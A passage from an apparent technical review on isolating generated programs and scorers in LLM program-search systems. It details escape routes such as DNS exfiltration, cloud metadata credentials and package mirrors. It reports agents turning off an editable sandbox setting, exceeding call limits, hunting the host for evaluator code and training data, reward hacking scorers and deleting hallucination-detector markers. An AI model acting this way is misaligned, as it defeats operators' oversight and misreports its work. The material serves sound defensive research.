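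The common ranking of microVMs above gVisor needs a qualification. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) places gVisor below Kata Containers, which run each container in a small virtual machine, because the host handles some of gVisor's system calls. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted how many of 14 kernel features with a history of security flaws a program could reach. It reached 5 in gVisor and 7 in E2B, which uses Firecracker, but 11 and 12 in two other microVM products and 11 in Daytona. A reachable feature is not necessarily exploitable, and in a microVM most of these features belong to the guest's kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel is still inside the virtual machine. The differences among the microVM products are more informative than the comparison with gVisor. The product that scored 12 exposed the host's virtualization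 interface to the program inside, which a program search is unlikely to need.

Updates matter as much as architecture. E2B's default for self-hosting customers was a Firecracker build that nobody had updated for 399 days. A lack of published flaws may also just mean that nobody has examined an engine. Andronchik and Lokhmakov make this point about libkrun, which had no published flaws and no public program of automated testing.

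| Method | Trusted computing base | Start-up | Running cost | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source checks | Checker, interpreter, permitted libraries, host kernel | Almost none | Almost none | Yes, if the checker permits the library |
| Kernel limits (Sandlock) | Host kernel, supervisor | About 6 ms | None measurable on Redis; 35 microseconds per supervised exchange | Possible, with the driver exposed |
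| Container (Docker) | Host kernel, container engine | About 260–300 ms | 24% less Redis throughput | Yes, with the driver exposed |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | Sentry, Gofer, part of the host kernel | About 200 ms | Under 1% for most of Ant's applications; 20–40% on file reads in another deployment | Some Nvidia models, with the driver exposed |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | Monitor, KVM and part of the host kernel, processor | About 100–125 ms | Small for computation, higher for disk access | No |

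The start-up column combines figures from different sources. Wang and Zheng list 100 ms for Firecracker and 200 ms for gVisor, but the only alternative they benchmarked was Docker. The figures also measure different things. Firecracker's includes starting a virtual machine but not preparing an image. Kata Containers do both, and *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) reports that they start more slowly than Docker.

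Sandbox start-up time matters more in searches with many evaluations. At 300 ms each, starting sandboxes for a million evaluations takes 83 hours, or 2.6 hours if 32 evaluators share the work. For a search with 90 evaluations and 900 private experiments, it takes five minutes. Running many candidates in one sandbox would reduce the start-up time of a large search, but one candidate could then corrupt the next one's evaluation. It is better to use a snapshot, where the operator starts one clean environment, loads Python and its libraries, and gives every candidate a fresh copy. Sandlock makes about 1,900 such copies per second, so a million starts take about nine minutes, although all the copies share the host's kernel.

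### What a search needs from outside

A packing rule can run without any connection, but the search around it needs to reach a language model, software packages, and data, and to return results. These four needs are narrow, and each can be met without giving the sandbox internet access, which is the easiest solution but removes the network boundary.

**Model calls.** In FunSearch, the improver prompts the model and the candidates run on other machines, so no candidate needs access to a model. An agent with a fixed control loop can run the loop outside the sandbox, call the model from there, and send only the model's shell commands inside. A self-modifying agent rewrites its own loop, so the loop has to run inside the sandbox and still reach a model.

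The solution is a model-call service on the host or on a separate machine. The agent sends it a prompt through a single local channel. The service checks the size of the request, adds the access key, forwards the request to one fixed provider and model, and returns the text of the answer. It also keeps the log. The agent never holds the key, so it can't leak the key, use it after the run or spend more than the run's allowance.

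A run can exceed its allowance if the service subtracts the cost of each request only when the answer arrives. If a run has $0.50 left and the agent sends ten requests at once, each costing up to $0.10, the service will approve all ten and overspend by up to $0.50. Reserving the maximum cost before forwarding each request would limit the service to approving five.

The service should also build each request from scratch instead of forwarding whatever the agent sends. Some model providers can search the web, fetch a linked file or run code on request, and an agent that can turn on these options can reach the internet through the provider. Even then, the provider sees whatever the agent writes in its prompts. This is another instance of Lampson's legitimate channel, and an operator with secret data can close it only by running the model locally.

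For most searches, the operator knows in advance which packages are needed, and can install fixed versions of them in an image and make it read-only before the search begins. The operator also knows in advance which benchmark repositories the Darwin Gödel Machine will work on, and can build a separate image for each.

If agents need new packages for tools they invent, they can request them, and a separate build process can add them to the next image. That process has to download files and run installation scripts written by strangers, so it needs its own sandbox, without keys or private data. A local package mirror is more convenient, but it is safe only if someone fills it beforehand and then disconnects it from the internet. A mirror that fetches missing packages on demand uses its own internet access to carry out the agent's requests, and OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a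 package service.

Wang and Zheng describe a compromise in which a sandbox has network access while installing packages but loses it before running the tests. This reduces the exposure but doesn't remove it, since installation scripts are also programs and run with network access. The approach is also unsuitable if the sandbox already contains private data when installation starts.

A candidate program that reads its data from a snapshot, a read-only copy that the operator makes before the run, doesn't need the network connection and password that a live database requires. Using a snapshot also prevents candidates from exchanging messages through a shared database, and it lets the operator repeat an evaluation later on the same data. The snapshot should exclude anything the candidate shouldn't see, such as hidden tests.

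The host should restrict what it accepts back from a generated program. A packing rule has to return one number per bin, so the host should accept only the expected count of numbers, within a size limit and before a deadline, and read them as plain data. Python's pickle format is a poor choice for returning results because loading a pickle file can run code on the host. A coding agent returns a patch, which is longer, but the same rules apply. The host stores the patch as text and applies it only inside the next sandbox.

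These arrangements separate three things that Wang and Zheng, following the programmer Simon Willison, call dangerous in combination: private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. They suggest splitting a task into stages with different permissions. In a program search, the stage that calls the model would have no private data, and the stage that runs candidates on private data would have no network. The split limits what each stage can reach, but a corrupted candidate can still send misleading text to the next stage through the permitted channel.

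### Closing the network by default

The safest option is to give a candidate no network device. If some traffic is unavoidable, the operator should deny everything by default and permit only individual destinations. This rule has to be enforced outside the sandbox, on the host or a router, because an agent with administrator rights inside a virtual machine can disable a firewall there. A proxy setting isn't enough either, because programs can ignore it unless every other route is closed. The rule also has to cover both IPv4 and IPv6, since an IPv4 filter doesn't block IPv6 traffic.

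An allowlist of addresses and ports can permit more than the operator intended, because many services can share one address. Wang and Zheng therefore call such a list necessary but not sufficient and add rules about the host name, path and type of request. Encryption hides these details from a filter, but the operator can make the sandbox trust the operator's own certificate so that a local proxy can decrypt and inspect the traffic. Without that step, Sandlock relies on the address allowlist for encrypted traffic.

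Even if a sandbox perfectly restricts which destinations a candidate program can contact, the program could log in to a permitted storage service or model provider with someone else's credentials and leave data in that person's account. A service outside the sandbox prevents this by supplying its own key and discarding any key the program sends.

**Name resolution.** Before contacting a host by name, a program queries a resolver for the address. The resolver forwards the query to the server responsible for that name, which may belong to anyone. The name in the query can carry data, and 200 yes/no labels fit easily in one name. A program can therefore send data out of a sandbox that blocks all other traffic but answers arbitrary name queries. A host name may also point to a harmless address when the filter checks it and to an internal machine a moment later. Sandlock looks up each permitted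 name once, when the sandbox starts, and keeps that address for the whole run. It doesn't accept wildcards, because it must look up every name beforehand. A long run may lose contact with a service that moves to another address. A sandbox whose only channel is a local one to a model-call service needs no resolver.

Cloud providers run a metadata service at a special local address, where each virtual server can look up information about itself. The service can also issue temporary credentials for the server's role, the set of cloud permissions that the operator gave it. A program in a container may be able to request these credentials as if it were the server. Rules that filter only internet traffic can miss the address because it is local. The operator should block it explicitly, turn on the provider's protections for the service, and give the server a role without permissions, so that stolen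 credentials grant no access.

Credentials can also reach a sandbox through environment variables, which a process normally passes on to the programs it starts, and through home folders and configuration files in an image. Starting with a clean environment and allowing only a short list of variables is safer than trying to remove every secret by name. The container engine's control socket looks like a file, but exposing it is especially risky because a program that can write to it can usually start a new container with access to the whole host.

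An operator can find transitive paths by checking what each permitted service will contact on request. A service with fixed destinations, such as one model at one provider, adds little to the agent's reach. A service that accepts a destination from the agent, or downloads whatever the agent names, lets the agent reach everything the service can. Under Lampson's rule, such a service must itself be confined or trusted. Trust is hard to justify for a package server that nobody designed as a security barrier.

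### Tracing one packing rule

When a model writes a new version of `heuristic`, the operator runs it in a microVM without a network device. The microVM's image is read-only and contains Python and NumPy. One local channel sends the program the item size and the free space in each bin, and returns its ratings. The table lists the connections that the program could attempt.

| Attempted connection | Control that stops it |
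|---|---|
| A server on the internet | No network device |
| A name resolver | No network device and no resolver in the image |
| The language model's provider | No network device; the key is in the model-call service |
| The model-call service | The host attaches its channel only to the improver |
| A package index or mirror | No network device; the packages are in the image |
| The cloud metadata service | No network device; the server's role has no permissions |
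| Another candidate on the same host | Separate virtual machine, no shared writable files |
| The host's databases and control sockets | The host doesn't attach them |
| The archive and the logs | Only the host writes them |
| The host's kernel | Guest kernel, virtualization hardware, and a filter on the monitor |
| The result channel | Permitted; the host checks type, size and time |

Five rows of the table rely on the absence of a network device as their main control. If someone adds a device by mistake, all five lose that control, and only some have a second one. The missing key and the empty role would still protect the accounts, but nothing in the table would stop an upload. To add a second barrier against uploads, an operator can block all traffic from the evaluation servers at the router, except for the results.

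A container with its own empty network namespace gives similar protection in most rows, but not in the one on the host's databases and control sockets. Some local services listen on a socket in the file system, which a network namespace doesn't block, so the candidate can reach such a service if the operator shares the folder containing its socket.

In either design, information can still leave the sandbox through the ratings, which have to get out, and through running time, which can serve as a covert channel. The host should therefore report only as much about running time as the search needs.

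The same table for a self-modifying coding agent would have more permitted rows. The agent may use the model-call service, read the packages and return a patch of many thousands of characters. It also runs for hours with a shell, so it has far more opportunity than a packing rule to look for a weakly enforced restriction.

### What published systems enforce

Published descriptions of program search systems often mix controls that a computer enforces with requests that a model may ignore. The released FunSearch code doesn't include the sandbox for executing untrusted programs, according to the release notes reproduced in jonppe's *FunSearch*, another public port. Anyone who runs the code therefore has to supply a sandbox, and outsiders can't inspect the one behind the published results.

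jonppe offers two replacements. One runs each candidate as a separate process, which the developer calls "not fully safe" and intends mainly to keep invalid code from breaking the search. The other leaves the search on the host and starts separate Docker or Podman containers for the candidates. kitft kept both options and added the checks on imports and function names. The container option is more secure, but in kitft's port it doesn't support parallel evaluation, so a user who wants speed has to take the weaker one.

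kitft's recommended Docker command shows how much depends on such choices. It starts a single container for the whole search and passes in a file with keys for up to seven services, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It sets no limit on the container's network, and it couldn't cut the connection altogether, because the search calls the models from there. It also shares two of the host's folders without marking them read-only. One holds the backups of the archive and the other holds the problem specifications, which include the scoring functions. With the process option, the candidates run in this same container. If one of them got past the name check, the container would protect most of the host's files but not the keys, the network connection, the backups or the scorer.

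kitft's README can't establish what the program does, because it names the process sandbox as the default in one place and the container sandbox in another. It also doesn't mention whether the process sandbox removes the keys from a candidate's environment. Settling either question would require reading the source code or testing a running system.

AgenticEvolve relies on its prompt for isolation, telling the model that each analysis script runs in a fresh temporary folder and asking it not to touch files outside that folder. Peng and colleagues ran the scripts and candidate programs as ordinary processes on the host, with whatever access the user account had, and checked for violations afterwards.

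The audit found that 120 of 131 failed evaluations in the bin-packing and scheduling runs revealed the evaluator's location on the disk through an error message. No program in those runs used the location or read a file outside its folder. In a later experiment on discovering equations, after an error message revealed the location, one analysis script searched the host's home and temporary folders for the evaluator's source code and tried to load it. Both attempts failed, and the agent didn't try again. In an earlier batch of equation runs without the analysis tool, candidates on one island used a similar leak to find and load the training data, and the search then carried the result to the other islands.

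Peng and colleagues replaced that batch. The new version restricts feedback and rejects candidates that call file functions or import anything except NumPy and Python's mathematics library. This enforces part of the request, but only by checking source code. They state that real boundaries around files would require an operating-system sandbox. Their audit searched for patterns including file access and references to host folders, but the published list doesn't mention network connections. They also note that an audit of records can't rule out effects that left no trace in them.

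Zhang and colleagues report that every Darwin Gödel Machine agent ran in an isolated sandbox with strict time and resource limits, limited network access and no ability to modify the host. They monitored the agents' performance and code changes, kept a complete record of the modifications, and found no sign of harmful behavior. But the paper's safety discussion and ethics statement don't name the sandbox technology or the permitted network destinations, so "limited" could mean access to one model API or to the whole internet except a few sites. The difference matters because the agents had a shell and used commercial models through the providers' APIs, and one run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

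The ethics statement also leaves unclear whether the agents were allowed to edit their evaluation harnesses. It restricts self-modification to "the agent's own Python codebase and evaluation harnesses", but the safety discussion mentions only the codebase, so the ethics statement may just be loosely worded.

A better description would include each permitted destination, the component that enforces these limits, the sandbox's versions and settings, and a test of the isolation. Before each run, the operator can start a harmless program that attempts every forbidden connection in a list like the one for the packing rule, and cancel the run if any attempt succeeds. This test catches a forgotten network device or an exposed folder, but it can't detect a kernel flaw or a route missing from the list.

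## Separating generated programs from the scoring code

Blocking a sandbox's network access doesn't protect the score if the generated program and the scorer both run inside it. They may share a process, memory, a writable file system or a clock, and the score is valid only if the generated program doesn't tamper with any of them.

### How a shared process spoils the score

The bin-packing problems that Peng and colleagues used consist of 120 items with whole-number sizes from 20 to 100, and bins that hold 150. A simple scorer for such problems might look like this:

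```python
import random
from candidate import heuristic

def evaluate():
    bins_used = 0
    for _ in range(100):
        items = [random.randint(20, 100) for _ in range(120)]
        bins_used += pack(items, heuristic)
    return -bins_used / 100
```

The second line loads the candidate into the scorer's own process. `pack` puts each item in the bin that `heuristic` rates highest and returns the number of bins.

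Suppose the model writes a version of `heuristic` that draws one random number to break ties. At the start of each call, it resets the random-number generator to a fixed seed, a routine way to make results repeatable. But Python's `random` module has one default generator per process, and the scorer also uses it to create the test problems. The scorer therefore creates every problem after the first from the same generator state, so 99 of the 100 problems in its reported average are identical, with the same 120 items.

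The search then selects for lucky seeds. The total size of 120 random items has a standard deviation of about 1.7 bins. Averaging over 100 different problems reduces that to 0.17 bins, but averaging over copies of the same problem doesn't reduce it. Among 1,000 candidates with different seeds, the luckiest would save about five bins by drawing small items. A perfect packing rule would save only about three, because best fit exceeds the theoretical minimum by about 6.5% on these problems.

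A private generator for the scorer would fix this bug. But the process also contains the scorer's variables, open files and loaded libraries, and the scorer's author can't anticipate what programs that haven't been generated yet will do to them.

Running a candidate in a separate process doesn't isolate it enough if that process starts as a copy of the scorer. In LLM-SR, an earlier system for discovering equations, each candidate runs in a fork of the main process, a copy that includes everything in memory. Peng and colleagues point out that the main process holds the test data, so every candidate starts with a copy of it. None of the candidates they audited used it. A process that starts from a clean image doesn't have the test data in memory.

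### Building the separation

The stronger design runs the candidate alone and accepts only plain data from it, as with any result that leaves a sandbox. A separate checker process examines the data's type, shape and size before the scorer does any arithmetic.

Zelikman and colleagues learned the value of such checks from STOP. Their scorer counted the predictions that matched the true labels and divided by the number of labels. A generated program returned its array of predictions in an unexpected shape, and the scorer reported an accuracy above 1,000%. NumPy's rules for mismatched shapes can produce such a figure. If 100 predictions are in a column and 100 labels are in a row, NumPy compares every prediction with every label. If half of the 10,000 pairs match, the scorer divides 5,000 matches by 100 labels and reports 5,000%. Running the program and the scorer in separate processes would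 not have caught this error on its own.

Output checks have limits too. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for rules that decide which tokens (pieces of text) a language model keeps in its working memory when space is short. The first version of the interface didn't check whether a rule kept more tokens than its budget allowed. A later version required the exact number, with no duplicates and only positions that exist. The longest run used this stricter version and still produced a reward hack at iteration 1,264. Markers in the file showed which part the model was allowed to edit, but the software that applied the edits didn't enforce them, so an edit could rewrite the function that selected the tokens, which was supposed to be locked.

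Restricting edits seems to help when the restriction is enforced. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) reports that reward hacking is more frequent and subtler when models rewrite whole files than when they make limited edits, and it advises removing code that doesn't need to evolve. Moving the fixed code to a separate process applies this advice more strictly.

*Progress over Points* (2025) describes a search for faster ways to train a small language model. The candidate may edit anything, but at run time the scoring environment restores its own data selection, sequence length and loss function (the formula that measures prediction error). This also rules out legitimate improvements to the loss function, a tradeoff the paper accepts. If the candidate runs in the same process after the replacement, it could still change the values again. Having the candidate return its predictions and computing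 the loss outside the candidate's process would be safer.

A program can return data in the right format without doing the job. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) audited the winners of 600 search runs on five tasks. In a scheduling task, the best program scored five times the baseline by placing only 3 of 300 transactions. In another task, Cloudcast, programs had to find a cheap plan for broadcasting data through a network. The scorer took prices from data the candidate had submitted, so some plans were scored at a fraction of their true cost. A scorer should therefore check that the work is complete, accept only decisions from the candidate, and get facts such as prices from its own data.

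In the same audit, the scorers for two geometry tasks checked the output fully, and all 240 winners on those tasks were sound. This is only weak evidence for output checks, because a set of points in a square is also easier to check than a broadcast plan.

The scorer keeps the expected answers and gives the candidate program only the inputs it needs. In Peng and colleagues' work on equation discovery, the evaluator passes the candidate symbols instead of numbers, gets a formula back, and fits its constants to the data. Candidates in an earlier batch loaded the training data from disk, so this kind of interface also needs file permissions that block such access.

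The scorer also measures each candidate's run time, from sending the input to receiving the complete output. A candidate that timed itself could get the figure wrong by accident, for instance by starting the timer after a slow setup.

Each run begins from a clean snapshot. Before the run, the host computes a fingerprint of the candidate's source code. Only the scorer may write scores to the archive, and it files each score under that fingerprint so that a candidate can't earn a score with one program and have another stored in its place.

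### Who may read and write what in bin packing

In the bin-packing search, the scorer holds the full list of items and its own record of the free space in every bin. For each item, it sends the candidate the item's size and the free space in each bin that has room. The checker confirms that the candidate returned one finite rating for each of those bins, then sends the scorer the bin with the highest rating. The scorer confirms that the item fits and updates its record.

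| Data | Improver | Candidate | Checker | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate's source code | Write new versions | Read | None | Read |
| Current item and free space | None | Read a copy | Read the number of bins | Read and write |
| Later items | None | None | None | Read |
| Ratings | None | Write | Read | None |
| Chosen bin | None | None | Write | Read |
| Theoretical minimum of bins | None | None | None | Read |
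| Scorer's code | Description only | None | None | Read |
| Scores in the archive | Read | None | None | Write |

The candidate can overwrite its copy of the free space without affecting the count. It also has no access to later items, because the scorer sends them one at a time. Sending the whole list at once would have turned the online problem into a much easier one.

The checker is the most exposed trusted part because it reads data from untrusted code. A candidate that took over the checker could choose the bins, which it is already allowed to do, but it couldn't read later items, overfill a bin or write a score.

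A test with 100 lists of 120 items needs 12,000 message exchanges. At the 55 microseconds that Wang and Zheng measured for a supervised network exchange, these add about 0.7 seconds per candidate. The delay is tolerable here, but it could make up most of the measured time if candidates were scored on running time.

### Speed, GPUs and language-model judges

When the score depends on speed, a time measured from outside the candidate program includes start-up, messages and interference from other work on the machine. The operator can reserve processor cores for the test, alternate the candidate with a reference program and take the median of several runs. The inputs should change between runs so that a candidate can't return a stored result. The scorer should also check the output of every timed run, because a candidate tested separately for correctness and speed may give correct answers in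 the first test and fast but wrong answers in the second.

A program's score can depend on how fast it runs even when the score isn't meant to measure speed. Four of the 90 final packing and scheduling programs in the experiments by Peng and colleagues tuned their own parameters while loading until a time limit expired, so they would have completed less tuning on a busier machine. Re-evaluation changed one of the four scores by less than 0.001 and left the others unchanged, so the effect was small.

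GPU programs need further precautions because a GPU has its own memory. If the scorer computes the correct result there and then runs the candidate in the same process, the candidate may receive a block of memory that still contains that result. A faulty program that computes nothing and returns that block would pass. The scorer should therefore run the candidate first, in a separate process, copy its output to ordinary memory and end the process before computing the correct result. GPU memory may not be cleared between processes, depending on the driver and its settings, so a cautious operator overwrites it or gives the candidates a separate GPU.

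A program usually hands work to the GPU and continues before the work is done, so the scorer must wait for all of it to finish before stopping the clock. Investigators have found faults in scorers for GPU programs.

A language model used as a judge can't be fully separated from the candidate, because it has to read what the candidate produced. That text may contain instructions to the judge or comments that praise the solution. The operator can deny the judge tools and write access, remove comments from the code it reads, and accept only a number in a fixed range. Conventional checks should run first, so that the judge can't award points to an invalid solution, such as a packing with missing items.

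Some systems use a language model to inspect code alongside a conventional scorer. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) trains models for machine-learning engineering, and some of the smaller ones began submitting a shuffled sample answer file as their solution. A judge therefore reads the code before it runs. Code that the judge flags doesn't run and receives a reward of −0.5. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) inspects programs after scoring. A separate agent session reads each program that passed, and the search can't use flagged programs as parents.

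An inspector that misses few exploits may still let one through over a long search, and selection can then spread it. If the inspector misses 5% of exploits, independently of one another, and the search produces 100 of them, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

### Scorers that evolve

Sometimes nobody knows in advance how to write a useful scorer. For example, a robot needs at least 15 correct moves to solve the Tower of Hanoi with four cubes, so early programs nearly always fail, and a pass-or-fail test doesn't show which ones came close. *MEMENTO* (Sygkounas, Aregbede and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write the scorer too.

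The researchers recorded ten runs of an initial robot program and had eight candidate scorers grade the same recordings. A language model voted ten times on which scorer was best, and the winner was the basis for eight new scorers. After five rounds, the system froze the last winner and began searching for better robot programs. A separate test recorded whether the robot had completed the task, but the search never used its result.

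With the evolved scorers, the final programs completed the Hanoi task in 97% of runs and a household task in 100%, averaged over three repetitions. When a language model wrote the scorer in a single attempt, no final program completed either task. The fitness scores for Hanoi were 0.99 and 0.42, but they came from different scorers, so the gap between them has no clear meaning. The success rates can be compared because they came from the same test.

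Sygkounas and colleagues also compared fitness with success for 54 selected programs per task and found correlations of 0.92 for Hanoi and 0.87 for the household task. These figures probably overstate the scorers' accuracy because the 54 programs come from six successive generations of the same nine runs, and any two quantities that rise during a run will correlate. The voting model was shown only how each scorer graded the initial program, and nothing in the procedure tested how the frozen scorer would grade skilled behavior, or a trick, before the search began to rely on it.

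Scores are comparable only if the scorer's code, the test cases and the resource limits are the same for every program the search compares. If the operator replaces the scorer partway through, the new version has to re-score every program that can still become a parent. Each score must also be labeled with the scorer's version.

At least one test outside the scorer must stay fixed for the whole run, and neither the programs nor the process that revises the scorer can be allowed to change it. Otherwise, a rising score may only mean that the revised scorer gives higher scores to the same programs. In bin packing, an evolved scorer might reward rules that avoid small, unusable gaps, while the fixed test still counts the bins used. The operator could also keep a few reference programs and reject any new scorer that ranks them in the wrong order. These could include a known cheat, a rule that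 opens a new bin for every item, and best fit.

Test cases can also evolve. In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to write code and another to write tests that the code fails. They argue that a single model doing both jobs would write trivial tests for its own code, so they gave the two models opposing rewards. A fixed reference solution checks every test and corrects any wrong answers in it. The system also stores tests that earlier solutions failed. Once a question has stored tests, they determine half of the code model's reward.

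The store of tests makes the reward steadier, but it can't show progress over the whole run because tests leave it when solutions pass them. The separation in *Code-A1* also covers only the two models. Wang and colleagues join each solution to its tests before running them in a sandbox, so from the description, the code and its tests seem to end up back in one program.

### What the improver should see

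Withholding all information about the scorer makes the improver waste attempts, but revealing every detail lets it target the scorer's weaknesses. STOP provides evidence for showing more, since non-trivial improvements were rarer when the improver received only a plain-English description of the scorer. Zelikman and colleagues give no figures for the difference, and the result comes from an early version of GPT-4, so the difference may be smaller for current models. However, hiding a check reduced gaming in an experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine.

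An operator can act on both results by explaining the scoring rule and hiding the cases. When STOP improved its own improver, it similarly described the score as an average over a set of tasks but didn't include the tasks.

Hiding the scored cases hurts results less if the improver can generate its own. Peng and colleagues told their agents how the packing problems were generated but kept the 100 scored lists hidden. Agents that could run experiments on lists they made themselves had an average excess of 3.4% to 4.5% on the hidden lists, depending on the model, compared with 5.5% to 6.3% for agents that could not run experiments.

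The hidden cases must also be hard to guess. In three analyses, the agents tried to reconstruct hidden problems from the returned scores, for example by trying random seeds, and failed each time. In one run the model claimed to have found the right seed, but only 1.1% of the item sizes matched, about what chance would produce with 81 possible sizes. A predictable seed would have made the scorer more vulnerable.

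Generated programs can use the scorer to run experiments and report the results through error messages. In a run without the experiment tool, a candidate simulated about 150 packing rules while it was loading and returned their ranking in an error message. The ranking revealed no hidden data, but it gave the model a way to experiment that the run was supposed to remove. Under a later restriction, the model sees only the error's type and location, plus any message that the evaluator itself wrote.

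Testing programs in stages lets the operator give the search detailed feedback while keeping some test cases secret. The first stage can use open examples and return an explanation of every failure. Programs that pass move to a second stage, which uses hidden cases and returns only a rounded score. A final stage uses held-out cases and returns nothing to the search.

Searches already test programs in stages to save time. In the KV-cache search, programs with valid syntax first ran on 2% of the benchmark, which took 60 to 90 seconds. Only about 12% of all programs went on to a second test of 300 to 450 seconds. This brings the average to about 120 seconds per program, compared with about 375 if every program went straight to the second test. If the second test used hidden cases, only about an eighth as many programs would be scored on them, which would lower the limit on how much the scores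 could leak about those cases.

Sygkounas and colleagues evolved household programs in a single kitchen. The programs solved only two or three of the 29 kitchens, including that one, and a held-out stage would have caught this failure. A search in three kitchens produced programs that succeeded in 78% of runs in the other 26. An operator who adjusts the search after seeing such a result needs new held-out cases for the next run, because the old ones have now influenced the search.

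### Re-scoring the finalists

The best scores at the end of a search are too high on average because the search picked those programs partly for luck. Re-scoring the finalists on new problems removes most of this bias. If the operator also uses the new scores to choose a winner among ten finalists, some of the bias returns, and the published score should come from a third set of problems.

The re-scoring should use a new scorer written from the task description, independently of the original. Running the original again reveals unstable scores but repeats systematic errors. When Oved and colleagues re-ran the Cloudcast winners, the false prices came out exactly as before. Only comparing a candidate's network data with the real network revealed them. Seven of the 120 winners couldn't be re-run, so their scores remain unconfirmed.

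Such an audit needs to re-run only some of the programs. Oved and colleagues went through each run in order and re-executed a program only if its recorded score beat the best one that had already passed, which took about six executions per run instead of 200. On the transaction task, one search method had appeared to do 5.06 times as well as independent sampling with the same number of tokens. After the audit, it did 1.02 times as well.

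An audit at the end of a run can't recover the search effort wasted on an exploit. In the worst transaction run, the 69 best distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had its score. Oved and colleagues had to drop three runs because the exploit filled the top of those runs' archives. They recommend storing a single number during the search for how much of the task each candidate completed. A scorer that checks this number immediately can reject an incomplete schedule before it becomes a parent.

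## Experiments on searches that bypass their own restrictions

A well-built sandbox keeps its controls where generated code can't edit them. Several research groups have studied searches without that protection. In some, a restriction was in code the model could rewrite. In others, the only check on a program was a set of tests the model could see. The results show how often generated programs drop a restriction and whether the search then favors those programs.

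### A sandbox setting in editable code

The oldest figures, from 2023, come from STOP, whose improver rewrites itself. Zelikman and colleagues added the setting `use_sandbox=True` to the line where the seed improver scores a solution. They asked each of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 for 10,000 separate rewrites of this seed. They searched every rewrite for two strings, one that turned the setting off and one that executed code directly.

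| Rewrites with either string | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Seed without a warning | 0.42% (0.31–0.57%) | 0.12% (0.07–0.21%) |
| Seed with a warning | 0.46% (0.35–0.61%) | 0.17% (0.11–0.27%) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The warning was a comment on the same line telling the model not to change the setting. The rate was slightly higher with the warning for both models, but the increases could easily be chance. GPT-4's counts were 42 without the warning and 46 with it, so the warning might still reduce the rate slightly, but it is unlikely to reduce it by more than about a third.

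Where the rewritten code had comments on the change, they gave efficiency or something similar as the reason. One GPT-4 proposal ranked all new solutions by running them outside the sandbox, then ran the best few inside it. Zelikman and colleagues point out that the second step provides no security, because the code could already have deleted files during the first.

These figures are only a loose count of attempts, because Zelikman and colleagues searched the text of the rewrites and ran none of them. Their search would miss a rewrite that put spaces around the equals sign, and it would count a forbidden call in code that never runs. Turning the setting off took no skill, since it was a word in a file that the model had been asked to rewrite. The test therefore measures how often a model drops an unenforced restriction, and it can't show how often a program would escape from a virtual machine.

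Even a low rate matters in a long search. If each candidate independently has a 0.42% chance of dropping the restriction, the chance of at least one case among 1,000 candidates is

1 − (1 − 0.0042)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 98.5%.

The chance ranges from 95.5% to 99.7% across GPT-4's confidence interval and is 70% at GPT-3.5's rate. It would be 32% at GPT-4's rate for a run with only 90 candidates, like those of AgenticEvolve.

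Every rewrite in the test started from a seed with the sandbox on. Candidates in a real search aren't independent, because the descendants of a program that turned the sandbox off also start with it off, and it stays off unless the model restores it. Cases would therefore cluster, with none in some runs and many related ones in others.

At GPT-4's rate, 1,000 candidates would contain about four attempts to bypass the restrictions. If an enforced sandbox blocked all but one in 1,000 of them, the chance of a breach during the run would be about 0.4%. That one-in-1,000 figure is hypothetical, and a stronger model might make more capable attempts. None of the later experiments described here repeats STOP's count with a newer model, so they don't show whether the rate of attempts has changed since GPT-4.

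### Limits that cost points

Turning off a sandbox raises a program's score only if the sandbox slows the program down or blocks something useful. A resource limit nearly always lowers the score, so a search is likely to favor programs that break the limit.

STOP limited how often an improver could call the language model and the utility. When Zelikman and colleagues didn't strictly enforce these limits, most generated programs stayed within them at first. However, the programs that exceeded the limits performed better, and the improver selected them.

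This pressure can be strong. In the version of STOP with the sandbox setting, an improver may call the model five times and request up to five samples per call, for a total of 25. Suppose one sample in 100 is excellent. An improver that stays within the limit finds an excellent sample in 22% of runs. One that takes 250 samples does so in 92% of runs, although its search method is no better. A scorer that evaluates only the final solution can't distinguish a better method from a larger sampling budget.

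Zelikman and colleagues first put the written limits in the seed improver's prompt, which was part of the code under revision, and later versions often left them out for "simplification." The researchers then moved the limits into the description of the utility, which each improver receives from outside. They concede that a model may attend less to limits that are separate from the code it is improving.

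STOP enforced the limits by passing the language model to the improver as a software object with a fixed allowance. At least one proposed improver tried to create a new object with a larger allowance. Creating a new object inside the sandbox wouldn't increase the allowance if a service outside the sandbox counted usage.

STOP's array-shape fault, which produced an "accuracy" above 1,000%, involved no restriction, but it shows how an accidental scoring error can mislead selection. The published version of the task has 20 labels, each 0 or 1, so the faulty formula counts matches among all 400 pairs of predictions and labels, then divides by 20. Suppose 12 of the labels are 0 and eight are 1. Perfect predictions give 12 × 12 + 8 × 8 = 208 matches, an accuracy of 1,040%. A program that always answers 0 gets 20 × 12 = 240 matches, or 1,200%. The faulty formula therefore ranks a constant guess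 above a correct solution, and a search that relied on it would discard the correct one. The published scorer flattens both arrays before comparing them.

### Removing the evidence

An agent produced by the Darwin Gödel Machine, the archive-based search that rewrites whole coding agents, bypassed a restriction that was itself a safety measure. Zhang and colleagues were making a preliminary attempt to use the system to reduce hallucination, the tendency of language models to present invented material as fact. They checked the agents' behavior with a detector that relied on certain markers. One agent removed the markers, which defeated the detector without fixing the hallucination. Another agent improved without gaming the detector. Agents gamed it more often when they could see the checking functions.

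Hiding the functions makes deliberate tampering less likely, but an agent that can edit the markers can still remove them by accident during a cleanup. The host should write the evidence instead. For example, if a program outside the sandbox records which tools an agent has used, the agent can rewrite all of its own code without changing that record. A missing marker should also count as a failure, because otherwise the detector rewards agents for destroying the evidence.

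The same search, with the same goal, produced one agent that improved and another that only appeared to, so the operator couldn't tell from a rising score alone whether an agent's improvement was real.

### Gains that disappear in real use

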